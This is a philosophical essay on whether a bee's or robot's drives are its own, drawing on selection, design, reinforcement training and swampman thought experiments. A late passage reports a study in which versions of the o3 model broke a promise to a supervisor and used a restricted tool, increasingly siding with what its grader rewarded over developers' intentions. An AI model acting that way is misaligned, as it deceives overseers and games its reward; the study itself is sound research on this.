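So far we have treated selection as a substitute for a designer, but some people believe that the bee had a real one. In his 1993 book *Warrant and Proper Function*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that a thing functions properly when it works as its design plan specifies, in the kind of environment the plan was meant for. He thought nobody had explained proper function without a designer. To challenge theories based on selection, he imagined a dictator who has scientists cause a mutation that makes sight painful and almost useless, then kills people who lack the mutation. The damaged eyes spread because of what they do, but Plantinga denied that they work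 properly. He believed that God designed us and might have used evolution to do it.

Even if a god designed the bee, her circuits still register low sugar and send her towards flowers, and she still dies if she finds none. Bennett remarks in passing that one form of special creation could explain, as evolution can, why it is no coincidence that an animal has so many mechanisms that lead it to food.

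A biologist might not be able to tell whether a need was designed or evolved without a designer. Dennett imagines a world in which bioengineers have secretly helped natural selection along. Every biologist he asked agreed that artificial selection leaves no sure marks. Martians who received a laying hen, a Pekingese, a barn swallow and a cheetah might notice that the hen neglects her eggs, which is a clue that she was bred. But they could also mistake the swallow for a pet because it likes to nest in buildings. If having a designer made a need borrowed, we might study a bee for years without learning whether her hunger was her own.

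That alone does not refute the idea, since we can't tell who owns a bicycle by taking it apart either. But owning the bee would not give a god the bee's needs. A believer can hold that all creatures belong to their creator and still think that the bee needs the sugar and the creator does not.

On Moosavi's account, whether a bee's need for sugar is her own could depend on the god's motives. The need might be borrowed if the god made bees to pollinate orchards, but it would be her own if the god made them for their own sake. Yet two bees made for these different reasons could be exactly alike, and it is hard to believe that only one would have a need of her own.

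Someone could still separate the bee from the robot by saying that a god creates living things, while an engineer only builds machines. This may be true, but it distinguishes the two by what kind of thing they are, so it doesn't support the claim that the robot's need is borrowed because somebody designed it.

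## Drives produced by training

An engineer can train a robot to recharge itself without writing a docking routine. A network of adjustable numbers, called weights, controls the robot as it makes thousands of attempts at moving around a simulated house. A program scores each attempt, then changes the weights slightly to make behaviour that led to a good score more likely. Eventually the robot heads for its dock when its charge runs low, although nobody wrote an instruction to do this and the engineer may not be able to say which weights produce the behaviour.

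This drive fits neither side of the contrast between the bee and the robot well. It was not inherited from ancestors that fed and reproduced, but an engineer did not plan it as a routine either. The robot has it because of the drive's effects during training, which is close to how the selected-effects theory explains the bee's hunger. Yet the engineer chose the scoring and would have restarted the training if she had disliked the outcome.

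### Selection without copying

The main clause of Millikan's definition of proper function requires copying, but training changes a single network without copying anything. Millikan can still assign the resulting drive a derived function through the engineer's intentions, but that makes the drive look more like a routine written by a programmer than it is.

In 2017, Garson published a generalized version of the theory that dropped the copying requirement. On this version, a trait's function is whatever activity caused it to reproduce or persist better than other members of the same population. The sort of process he had in mind occurs in newborn mice, where several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre and the connections compete until, within a few weeks, all but one have withdrawn. The remaining connection has no offspring, but it outlasted its rivals because of what it did, and for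 Garson that can be enough to give it a function.

Persistence alone would be too weak a test of whether a trait is for something. Hard rocks outlast soft ones on a beach, but their hardness isn't for anything. Garson answers that the rocks do not form a population in the right sense, because one rock's survival makes no difference to another's. The robot's possible responses do affect one another, because their probabilities in any given situation must add up to one. Training therefore cannot make the robot more likely to leave for the dock without making some other response less likely.

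Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put the comparison with evolution into mathematics. They treat each possible pairing of a situation with a response as a member of a population. Let s be the amount of some trait that a pairing shows, and let w be the factor by which one training step multiplies its probability. The average level of the trait, T, then changes as follows:

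change in T = Cov(w, s) + E(w × change in s)

E is an average over the population, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when pairings with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The second term is zero if each response keeps its trait, as it does when the trait is observable, like a route. Suppose the robot follows the left-hand wall to its dock in half of its attempts (s = 1) and takes some other route in the rest (s = 0). One update multiplies the probability of wall-following by 1.2 and that of the other routes by 0.8. The average of w × s is 0.6, the average of w is 1 and the average of s is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and wall-following rises from 50 to 60 per cent of attempts.

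George Price published the Price equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related calculation to predict how far a behaviour will spread, based on how common it is when reinforcement learning begins and how much advantage it has under the reward. In both training and evolution, a variant that never occurs cannot spread.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the derivation of the Price equation assumes nothing about why some members of the population become more common. The equation would describe the rocks on a beach equally well. The causal fact that training strengthened docking *because* docking raised the score is what could give the robot's drive a function.

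*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) explains how the philosopher Nicholas Shea handles cases like the rocks and the leaking gas hose. Shea lists the processes that can produce real functions, rather than looking for one general rule that excludes such cases. His list includes natural selection and learning from feedback, because in nature both build complex systems that can reliably bring about an outcome in varied conditions. A list is less satisfying than a principle, but it means Shea doesn't have to define a population. Butlin extends this approach to machines. He adds that learning itself has a function in every real case, since either natural selection or a designer produced the capacity to learn, and he thinks this should make us more confident that the products of learning have functions too.

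### Dretske on reasons

Garson's and Shea's theories assign functions only to parts or features of a system, which leaves open whose needs those parts serve. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning could go further and enable a system to act for reasons of its own.

Butlin illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already enters a particular state whenever a red pellet is in view. When the bird pecks at pellets and finds them tasty, that state becomes connected to pecking, partly because it occurs when pellets are there. Dretske holds that the state now amounts to a belief that there is a pellet in front of the bird, and that the content of this belief helps explain the pecking. A thermostat also has an internal state that varies with the temperature and turns on the heating, but the reason for this connection was the engineer's,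 since she knew about the correlation and used it.

By Dretske's test, a bee's inborn hunger gives her no more of a reason than the thermostat has, because it comes from her ancestors' encounters with food rather than her own. What she later learns about particular flowers would give her a reason. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning has to set up the connection when evolution or design could set up the same one. Butlin grants Dretske the requirement, noting that without it we would have to count thermostats as agents. We would also have to count the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. These cases are a good reason to want some further condition, but they don't show that learning is the right one.

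In 1993 Dretske went further and argued that intelligence cannot be artificial, because genuine intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's book five years earlier had mentioned artificial networks that learn. The argument may confuse two things that "artificial" can describe. An engineer built the trained robot's hardware and its learning program, so those are artificial, but she did not put in the connection between low charge and docking. If the history of the connection is what matters, as it seems to be for the bird, the trained robot's reasons are as much its own as the bird's are.

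### Functions without goals

But if any kind of learning were enough, many programs would be acting for reasons. Butlin's main example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet assigned each image a probability for every category, and a procedure then compared this output with the correct label and adjusted the weights. Some internal patterns came to correlate with pandas, and because of this correlation, the program came to answer "panda" when those patterns occurred. AlexNet meets all of Dretske's conditions, but Butlin thinks it isn't pursuing anything.

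Butlin treats having a function and having a goal as different ways of being subject to a norm. A heart's function is to pump, which it can do well or badly, but it has no goals. AlexNet's weights likewise have functions, because training preserved the combinations that had the right effects. A goal, by contrast, belongs to a whole system. Butlin argues that training gives a system a goal only if the training is sensitive to the later effects of the system's outputs.

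AlexNet's training was not. In *supervised learning*, the feedback specifies the correct output for the latest input, and the output has no effect on which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a number, and the next situation depends partly on what the system has just done. To score well, the system has to learn how to get into situations where high rewards are available, even if getting there earns nothing. Butlin calls behaviour *instrumental* when a system produces it because it contributes to good performance over a whole episode. An agent, on his view, is a system that meets two conditions:

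- It responds selectively to its inputs as a result of a process that includes learning.
- That process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

The second condition has to be true of the learning itself. An engineer could program a robot to take the shortest route through a maze, and each turn would help it reach the exit, but the robot would have learned nothing.

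### One update, in numbers

Many reinforcement learners use *temporal-difference* updates. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas explains the idea with weather forecasts. On Monday, a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 per cent. If Tuesday's forecast puts it at 60 per cent, she can lower Monday's estimate right away, without waiting until Saturday to see whether it rains. The robot's program does the same with its estimates of future reward.

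Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that the program expects if the robot takes action a in situation s. The robot takes the action, receives a reward R and ends up in a new situation s′, where the best available action is a′. The error in the old estimate is

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The discount factor γ again makes later rewards count for less. The program then corrects the old estimate by a fraction of the error.

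Suppose that the robot earns points for cleaning floors and nothing for charging. It is halfway across a carpet with a low battery. The program expects 3 points from carrying on and 1 point from leaving for the dock, but learners of this kind sometimes try an action that looks worse, and this time the robot leaves. It earns nothing for doing so. However, a robot at its dock can soon clean several more rooms, and from earlier attempts the program values that situation at 10 points. With γ set to 0.9, the error is

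0 + 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

If the program corrects half of the error, its estimate for leaving rises from 1 to 5. That is higher than its estimate for carrying on, so the next time the robot is in this situation it will normally leave the carpet. The program will also tend to raise its estimate for whatever the robot did to get onto the carpet, because the best option there is now estimated at 5 points instead of 3.

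Nobody rewarded the robot for docking. Haas distinguishes reward from value. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself, whereas grinding the beans is valuable only as a step towards drinking it. Docking is likewise valuable only as a step towards what the robot was rewarded for. Nobody chose the charge at which the robot turns back either, which makes errors harder to identify. When the engineer typed 10 instead of 90, we could compare the number with the one intended. If a trained robot turns back at 35 per cent, we can judge whether that is too early or too late only by asking how well it serves the purpose of turning back.

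### Frozen robots, copies and mimics

On Butlin's view, a program can be an agent without temporal-difference learning. It can instead learn what its actions lead to and search ahead for the best sequence, or repeat a task many times and average the total reward that followed each action. A program that plans with a model its programmer supplied is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. Butlin later argues, in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), that systems that search ahead with a model may even be said to act for reasons.

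Engineers often switch off learning once a system performs well enough. Butlin still counts such a system as an agent because its past learning explains what it does. For the same reason, an untrained network that acts at random is not yet an agent, but it gradually becomes one as learning explains more of its behaviour.

Someone could record what the trained robot does in every situation, then use supervised learning to make a second robot that mimics it. The two robots would abandon the same carpets at the same moments, but Butlin holds that only the first is an agent, because the later benefits of docking shaped how it learned, whereas they affected the second only by influencing what was recorded.

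This verdict is hard to separate from the one about frozen systems. A company might freeze one trained network and load it into ten thousand robots, none of which ever ran out of charge during training. Under Butlin's conditions, these robots seem to count as agents because their behaviour results from the right kind of process, even though that process took place elsewhere. But the mimic's behaviour also results from that process, with one more step in between. The goal would then survive copying the weights but not copying the behaviour. Butlin can reply that the mimic's own weights came from a process that did not depend on consequences, but the ten thousand robots did no learning of their own.

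A newborn bee is much like those robots, because her hunger comes from trials that other bees went through. But natural selection is not learning, so Butlin's conditions imply that her first flight in search of food has a function but no goal, whereas a robot fresh out of its box has a goal. Butlin leaves biological cases for later work, but says it would support his account if most animals turned out to be agents. Bees would qualify once they had learned which flowers are worth visiting. Requiring learning may be acceptable in a theory of agency, but it would be strange in a theory of whose need it is, because the bee needs sugar just as much before she has learned anything about flowers.

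Butlin also argued in 2022 that language models such as GPT-3 were not agents. They had learned to predict the next word of existing texts, so nothing they produced in training affected what they received next. He said that to be an agent, a language model would need training in which its outputs affected its later inputs, and some way of evaluating whole sequences of outputs. Soubki and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has become a standard stage in training language models. In this stage, a model typically writes a complete answer, each word of which affects the words that follow, and then receives a score for the whole answer. By Butlin's conditions, many current models therefore probably qualify as agents.

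### Who chose the reward?

Even if the trained robot has a goal, an engineer decided that clean floors would earn points. One could argue that the robot's learned drive to recharge is therefore still the engineer's, since it exists only because it helped the robot earn those points.

Animals make this argument harder to accept. Juechems and Summerfield point out that nothing in nature assigns rewards to an animal's actions, and it isn't obvious that animals have a separate channel for receiving them. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the animal's brain has to work out what it is worth. *Where does value come from?* calls this the reward paradox.

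Part of the solution may be that the reward evolved. The brain has dedicated mechanisms for basic needs such as hunger, which send signals to the cells that respond to rewards. Juechems and Summerfield doubt that this is a full explanation, because a hamburger may be worth little to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. They suggest that people also acquire set points for things like financial security, and that the drive formula applies to these too. On this view, even laboratory rewards depend on the animal's condition. Water rewards a thirsty monkey, but the monkey stops working for it once it has drunk enough, and the experimenter usually ends the session then.

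The bee did not choose to find sugar rewarding any more than the robot chose to earn points for clean floors. If a learned drive belongs to whatever set the reward, then nothing the bee learns about flowers gives her a drive of her own. An engineer has wants, unlike natural selection, but that does not make the robot's drive the engineer's. The companies that bred broiler chickens had wants too, and the hens' hunger was still their own.

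A better contrast between the bee and the robot lies in how they work now, rather than in their origins. The robot's points came from training software that tracked how much floor was clean. After training, the points stop, and a robot whose learning is switched off contains nothing that registers whether leaving a carpet early is still worthwhile. The bee's source of reward is inside her, since food is worth more to her when she is hungry. But an engineer could give a robot the same arrangement by computing its reward from its own battery level and leaving its learning switched on. An evolved animal could also, in principle, follow a fixed habit that nothing inside it re-evaluated.

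### When training selects something else

Haas describes reward in machines as the researcher's way of communicating what she wants the system to achieve, but it can be a poor way to do so. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. Similarly, if the dock stood at the end of the left-hand wall in every training house, our robot might learn to follow left-hand walls. In a house with the dock on the right, it would then miss the dock and run out of charge.

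Sober illustrated the distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* with a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through a series of sieves. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small ones, because size determines which balls get through. On the selected-effects theory, a trait's function can only be something it was selected for.

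Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhikers" for traits that become more or less common in training although the reward doesn't explicitly target them. In one simulation, they gave a program 512 situations with 16 possible actions in each and rewarded it for the quality of its actions. They also labelled some actions with a trait that didn't affect the reward but was correlated with high or low quality. The trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and less common when it was correlated with low quality.

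Their experiment with a small language model is different. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half the training hints were right, the model followed almost every hint in later tests, where all the hints were wrong. The researchers count this as hitchhiking because the reward did not depend on hints. But following hints was presumably one way the model got its answers right, so training did select for it. On the selected-effects theory, the habit's function is to find correct answers, and wrong hints remove the conditions in which it worked. Normal mice became too lean on extra leptin for the same kind of reason. A trait may therefore have a function even if no engineer intended it.

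The robot that follows left-hand walls is another such case. Training strengthened the habit because it led the robot to the dock, so the habit's function is to get the robot to the dock. When the robot runs out of charge in the new house, it fails by two standards, its training history and the engineer's intention. These standards agree here, but they can conflict.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a conflict of this kind in o3, an OpenAI language model. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers intended or what it believed its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, would reward. These usually coincide. To separate them, the researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each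 on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then received a task it could complete only with that tool. A version from late in training broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar trend for preferences about coding style. The model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less.

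This is good evidence about o3, but the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The variety of the training may explain the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to propose that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, presumably because thinking about the grader can help with many tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

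Seeking a grader's approval is not strictly a drive, since it doesn't require an internal state that registers a deficit. But it raises the same question about norms. When the late version of o3 broke its promise, it failed to do what its developers intended. Yet if the disposition to satisfy graders spread because satisfying them raised the score, then on Garson's theory satisfying graders is the disposition's function, and the disposition was working properly. Both standards can apply at once. The developers are entitled to call the model faulty, and the training history explains why the fault is so persistent.

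A system's training history may also leave it unclear what the system is after. A model that cared about its developers' intentions and a model that cared about its grader would have earned the same scores wherever the grader rewarded what the developers intended. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. Butlin's account seems to imply that reinforcement learning gives all these models the same goal, greater reward, because that is what the learning process promotes. Højmark and colleagues instead ask whether a model's behaviour would change if it had different beliefs about the grader. They point out that a model can reliably earn high rewards without representing reward at all. Their test depends on how the model would behave now rather than on how it was trained, which makes it closer than Butlin's account to the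 way Bennett proposed to find out what an animal is after.

Suppose our robot trained in enormous houses and now returns to its dock whenever its charge falls below 70 per cent. In an ordinary flat this is a nuisance, because the robot spends half the evening charging. The owner gains nothing from the extra trips, and the engineer never wanted them. Moosavi's test for a borrowed need gives no clear answer here, because it is hard to say whom the trips are meant to serve. One could trace them to the engineer, whose scoring favoured the habit because she wanted clean floors, but she would consider it a defect and train it away if she could. Nor does the habit's history give us any reason to think the robot benefits from keeping its battery so full.

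## Swamp creatures: drives without a history

Every explanation so far of why a drive can succeed or fail is based on the past, whether ancestors, an engineer's intentions or training. We can test these explanations by imagining an animal that is just like an ordinary one but has no past. Philosophers call such animals swamp creatures.

### Davidson's double and Millikan's

The name comes from a 1987 paper in which the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody notices the change. Davidson denied that Swampman had any thoughts. He argued, for instance, that it could not recognise his friends because it had never met them.

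In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan quotes Davidson's passage beside one of her own from 1984, in which randomly moving molecules happen to form an exact double of the reader. She had claimed that the double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears. She points out that Davidson was concerned with the missing personal history, while she was concerned mainly with the missing evolutionary one. A person can lack one history without lacking the other. Someone whose brain connections all resulted from severe electric shocks would lack the right personal history but would still have human ancestors. For hunger, the evolutionary history seems more important, because a bee gets hungry before it has learned anything.

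Christopher Boorse raised the question about bodies before Davidson and Millikan raised it about thought. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, quotes his 1976 remark about lions. Boorse thought that if we discovered that the lion species had come into existence in a single unparalleled leap, we would still believe that lions' organs have functions. We would conclude that chance had once produced an intricate functional organisation.

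### The swamp bee

Suppose that lightning strikes a log beside a meadow and turns it into an exact duplicate of a hungry honeybee. She has the same feeding circuits and low blood sugar as the original, and her brain encodes the route to a hive she has never seen. She flies to the nearest clover and drinks. If there were no clover, she would soon die.

Her case gives us an argument against the historical theories:

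1. If those theories are right, a drive can meet or miss a standard only because of a history of selection, design or training.
2. The swamp bee has no such history.
3. Her hunger can still go right, as when it takes her to the clover, or wrong, as when it leaves her sitting still while she starves.
4. Therefore the historical theories are mistaken.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the theories has to reject the second or third premise. The swamp bee needs sugar to keep flying, which makes the third premise attractive. But a candle needs wax to keep burning in the same sense, and it hasn't failed at anything when it runs out of wax and goes out. To support the third premise, one would have to show that the bee is *supposed* to keep going.

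### A heart attack with nothing wrong

Millikan rejects the third premise. She holds that a swamp creature's organs work properly or improperly only relative to an observer's interests. If Swampman's brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking. She adds that Swampman is neither tall nor short, neither strong nor weak, because these words compare a creature with its biological group, and he doesn't have one. By the same reasoning, the swamp bee is neither a fast flier nor a slow one.

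Lalor illustrates the view by imagining that a blood clot lodges in one of his coronary arteries and gives him a heart attack. At that moment an exact double of him appears, also clutching its chest. On this view, something is wrong with Lalor but not with the double, because nothing determines that the pump in the double's chest is supposed to move blood. We think otherwise because the double looks so much like a human being that we judge it as one. We could equally judge it by the anatomy of Klingons, the aliens in *Star Trek*, and conclude that the artery is fine and other parts of the heart are faulty.

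The same goes for a duplicate of the mutant bee who was content at a starvation level of sugar. The mutant was defective by the standard of her ancestors. Her duplicate has no ancestors, so nothing in her would have malfunctioned, even though she would behave the same way and die at the same moment.

Millikan thinks an animal's ancestry determines which conditions are normal for it. The double has no ancestors, so appealing to normal conditions would not help to identify a fault in it.

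All this is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already think that standards come from history. To anyone else, the claim that nothing is wrong with a starving swamp bee sounds like a reason to give up the theory. Millikan therefore needs an independent reason to treat the swamp bee differently from the ordinary bee it resembles.

### Real kinds

Her reason is that the two bees do not belong to the same *real kind*. Millikan defines a real kind as a group about which we can make many fairly reliable generalisations that hold for a good reason rather than by luck. A student who tests one sample of sulphur learns about sulphur in general because all samples have the same inner structure. A student who dissects one frog also learns about other frogs, even though frogs differ in their genes. Frogs are alike because their genes are copies of earlier frogs' genes, because those genes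 have to work in combination, and because selection keeps removing harmful mutations.

None of this explains why the swamp bee resembles other bees. She belongs to a real kind with the forager she duplicates, since the two have exactly the same inner structure, and that forager belongs to a real kind with all other honeybees. But it doesn't follow that the swamp bee belongs to that second kind. Millikan considers an argument that seems to show otherwise: people generally salivate, so Davidson probably does, and so Swampman, his duplicate, probably does too. She accepts the conclusion but thinks it follows only by logic, because nothing about people *causes* things assembled in swamps to salivate. If lightning can make an exact copy of a human being, it can also make something one molecule different, then two, and so on through starfish and trees to the Eiffel Tower. No natural boundary in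 that series marks out a set of swamp people for a science to study.

Machines do better on this test than the swamp bee. Millikan counts the 1969 Plymouth Valiant, a car model, as a rough real kind because we can learn about one Valiant from another, and not by accident. Our cleaning robot and all others of its model would belong to a real kind for the same reason.

Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, doubts that kinds such as tigers are historical in the way Millikan thinks. On her account, tigers are alike because of how they are related to one another and to their environment, and these relations are not obviously facts about the past. Even where copying seems essential, there is a more immediate cause. The genes a tiger gets from its parents, for example, directly produce its stripes. This seems to support the case for the swamp bee, which has all the genes of an ordinary bee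 and is hungry for the same immediate reason.

Millikan could answer that genes explain why each bee is hungry but not why all bees are alike, because we would then have to ask why their genes are so similar. Ordinary bees have similar genes because the genes were copied, while the swamp bee has them by luck. That seems right about kinds, but it is less clear that belonging to a kind is what matters for hunger. Anything that burns sugar to fly and cannot make its own will come down unless it finds more. This generalisation holds because of chemistry, and it covers the swamp bee. Millikan can point out that something similar is true of aeroplanes and fuel, and that it doesn't show that anything is supposed to stay in the air. But the argument about kinds doesn't explain where the "supposed to" comes from either.

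### Whether the dispute is about words

Neander replied to Davidson's example with a swamp cow, a chance duplicate of a cow. According to Millikan, Neander's *Swampman Meets Swampcow* argues that philosophers should not change biologists' definition of a species. Under that definition, cows are born of cows, so the duplicate is not a cow. Millikan agrees about the definition but asks what depends on it, since the argument may show only how biologists use the word "cow".

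She compares the case to a story told by the philosopher William James. Some campers circle a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk keeps moving round so that its belly always faces them. They argue about whether they have gone round the squirrel. They have in the sense that they were north of it, then west, south and east, but not in the sense of getting behind it. These two senses almost always go together, so nobody had needed to choose between them. "Malfunction" might also have two senses that nobody had needed to separate, because ordinary bees have both a history of selection and a body that keeps itself going by feeding. The swamp bee is the first to have such a body without the history.

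The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* comes close to accepting this diagnosis for meaning. It distinguishes things that are *historically optimized*, because some process shaped them, from things that are *structurally optimized*, because we can predict a lot about them by assuming that they serve some purpose. Swampman's first thoughts are only structurally optimized. The author sees a reasonable case for basing meaning on either kind of optimization and leaves the choice to the reader, though both options have drawbacks. Atoms of gas must at some moment have drifted into the shape "1+1=2" somewhere in the universe. If structure is enough for meaning, that pattern means something although nobody wrote it. Requiring history avoids this result but implies that Swampman's first thoughts mean nothing either.

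We could likewise choose how to use the word "hunger", and for many purposes that would do no harm. But it won't do for someone who thinks the bee's need is her own *because* it evolved, since choosing how to use "malfunction" doesn't settle whose need it is.

One can also refuse to take the swamp bee seriously. The post cites David Papineau, who defends theories that base meaning on selection by comparing them with the discovery that water is H2O, much as Millikan defends her definition. On this view, invented creatures are no evidence against such theories. Millikan also reports a different objection from biologists, that large molecules such as haemoglobin do not form when their parts are simply thrown together, but need long chains of reactions in the right order.

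Millikan wonders whether physics offers a way around this. If Davidson's body can decompose in a swamp, then reversing the motion of every particle should put it back together. But the resulting creature would also live in reverse, with nutrients moving from his blood to his stomach and eventually becoming fresh hamburgers. Likewise, a swamp bee made this way would put nectar into flowers.

### Two laboratories

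Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, thinks that even a creature as ridiculous as Swampman can be informative if we use it properly. Richmond accepts that Millikan's point about real kinds defeats the usual argument, which treats Swampman as an *example* of a thing with thoughts, but proposes using him as an *illustration* of how scientific explanations work.

To study how frogs and toads catch prey, researchers move small cardboard shapes in front of the animals, which try to catch them. The cardboard is not prey, but if an animal responds to it just as it does to prey, the animal cannot be relying on any feature that the cardboard lacks. Similarly, Swampman lets us take away history and see whether our explanations still work.

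Suppose we send Swampman to one neuroscience laboratory and Davidson to another, without revealing which is which. Researchers at each laboratory have to explain how their subject remembers things and finds his way around. Richmond cannot see any way in which Swampman's laboratory would do worse. Its models would be just as accurate and just as useful to a doctor. So explanations of this kind do not depend on the subject's evolutionary history, and if we define mental representation by its role in them, we should leave history out of the definition.

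Compensation is a problem for real experiments of this type. If an animal can still do a task after surgeons remove part of its brain, that part may have been irrelevant, or another part may have taken over its function. Richmond argues that nothing similar can happen here, because the laboratories don't know which of them got Swampman and so have no reason to work differently.

If we send the forager to one laboratory and the swamp bee to the other, both laboratories will trace the same circuits and predict the same flights. This is good evidence that we can explain *how* hunger works without mentioning ancestors. But the selected-effects theory was meant to explain *why* the animal has hunger at all. If the second laboratory reported that its bee had feeding circuits because they had kept her ancestors alive, it would be wrong, because she has no ancestors. Richmond deliberately leaves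 aside questions about why an animal has a drive.

Malfunction is harder to classify because it seems to belong partly to both questions. If one laboratory received the mutant bee and a second received her double, both would report a faulty sugar sensor. Millikan would have to call the second report a mistake, but it would be an odd one, since the same repair would save either bee. She could add that the second laboratory knew what to count as a fault only because it had studied ordinary bees. In a sense, then, the history of other bees would after all compensate for the history the double lacks.

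Richmond considers a related worry, that we can explain Swampman only because we made him up to resemble Davidson, and replies that researchers also make their cardboard resemble prey on purpose. This reply is fair about circuits but less convincing about faults. A laboratory that received a swamp creature unlike any known animal could still map its circuits, but would have no textbook for identifying which of them were broken. It could only look at which ones kept the creature alive, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough to set a standard.

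### The swamp robot

If only selection and design can give a drive a standard, the swamp bee's drive to feed has none, while an ordinary cleaning robot's drive to recharge has at least its maker's. The robot would then fail if it didn't recharge, but the swamp bee's not feeding wouldn't count as a failure. This is awkward for anyone who started by thinking that a bee's need is her own and a robot's is borrowed, because nobody has ever wanted anything from the swamp bee, so she can hardly have borrowed her need.

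A fair comparison should also remove the robot's designer. Suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and produces an exact duplicate of the robot, which rolls off to look for a charging station. Dretske described a similar case, a chance duplicate of a Toyota Tercel. If the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't track the fuel level, we cannot call the gauge broken, because nobody put it there to measure anything.

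Moosavi's account of artefacts has the same implication. A robot that popped into existence in an empty house would have no functions, because it would serve nobody and nobody would have intended it to. It could acquire functions if a family moved in and came to rely on it for clean floors. But Moosavi does not mention ancestors when she argues that an organism's parts function for the organism's own good, so that argument seems to apply to the swamp bee as soon as it appears.

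Many people will feel that the swamp bee needs her sugar in a way that the swamp robot doesn't need its charge. If they are right, the difference would have to lie in what the bee and the robot are like now, because both have the same origin, a stroke of lightning.

### When would she acquire functions?

Most defenders of historical theories think a swamp creature could eventually acquire functions, but they disagree about how long that would take.

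The slowest way for swamp creatures to acquire functions is through their descendants. Honeybee workers rarely reproduce, so a better example is a group of solitary bees, created by lightning, that feed, mate and lay eggs. Their daughters would exist partly because hunger made the parents feed. Lalor counts this as natural selection, though a strange case of it, against the objection that selection normally favours traits one at a time and these bees arrived complete. The second generation could therefore have functions. Millikan's definition would presumably also require competitors, such as swamp bees whose hunger came too late. Either way, the first generation would have no functions, which Lalor thinks is wrong.

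Survival is a faster route to functions. Shea counts an organism's own persistence, along with natural selection and learning, among the processes that produce them. If a trait has helped keep an individual animal alive, that can be what the trait is for. In Shea's example, an earthquake in an engineer's workshop throws together a small robot that rolls along the bench and always stops at the same spot. Then a random event changes its settings so that it stops somewhere else. We cannot say whether the robot is now failing or succeeding at something new. But suppose the first spot has a power source, and the robot had already recharged there a few times before its settings changed. It is still running because it kept reaching that spot, so if it now stops elsewhere, it has failed.

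Shea draws the same conclusion about two swamp monkeys, one that reaches for grapes and one that always reaches fifteen degrees to the right of them. When they first appear, neither monkey's reaching counts as right or wrong. After a while the first monkey's does and the second's still doesn't, because only the first monkey's way of reaching has helped to keep it alive.

On this view, the swamp bee's hunger would have a function once she had drunk nectar a few times. Shea does not think we can assign it a function any earlier by counting whatever *would* help the bee survive, because almost anything would help in some circumstances, and a benefit that has not happened yet cannot explain what she is doing now.

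This is much easier to accept than the idea that a drive has no function until the creature has grandchildren, but it has some odd results. If the swamp bee finds no flowers on her first flight, she dies before her hunger acquires a function, so the flight does not count as a failure. Her sting is identical to an ordinary worker's, but using it on a mammal would probably kill her, so it is unlikely ever to acquire a function by helping her survive.

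The most important difficulty is that Shea's official definition counts contributions to survival only when the system is an organism, even though his own example is a machine. If we keep this restriction, the swamp bee gains a function by feeding but the swamp robot gains none by recharging, and we would want to know why being alive makes the difference. If we drop the restriction, a robot that nobody designed or uses could acquire a standard within a day or two, just by finding its charger.

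Shea also describes a version of the machine that learns. Its stopping place changes at random until it happens to recharge, and recharging then fixes the setting. Learning has made reaching the power source a function of the machine, and his definition does not limit learning to organisms. So the swamp robot could acquire functions even if we kept the restriction to organisms, as long as it could learn.

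Learning might be the fastest route, because Lalor thinks a single act can be enough. Suppose Swampman appears with his hand already moving to brush away a fly. At that instant nothing in his head is about the fly. But if there is a fly, his eyes follow it, and what he sees keeps the same brain activity going. From then on there is a reason why that activity continues, and Lalor thinks a historical theory should require nothing more. He compares this to someone riding a bicycle successfully at the first attempt. We still say she is riding, even though she never practised. The swamp bee's first sip of nectar could be enough in the same way.

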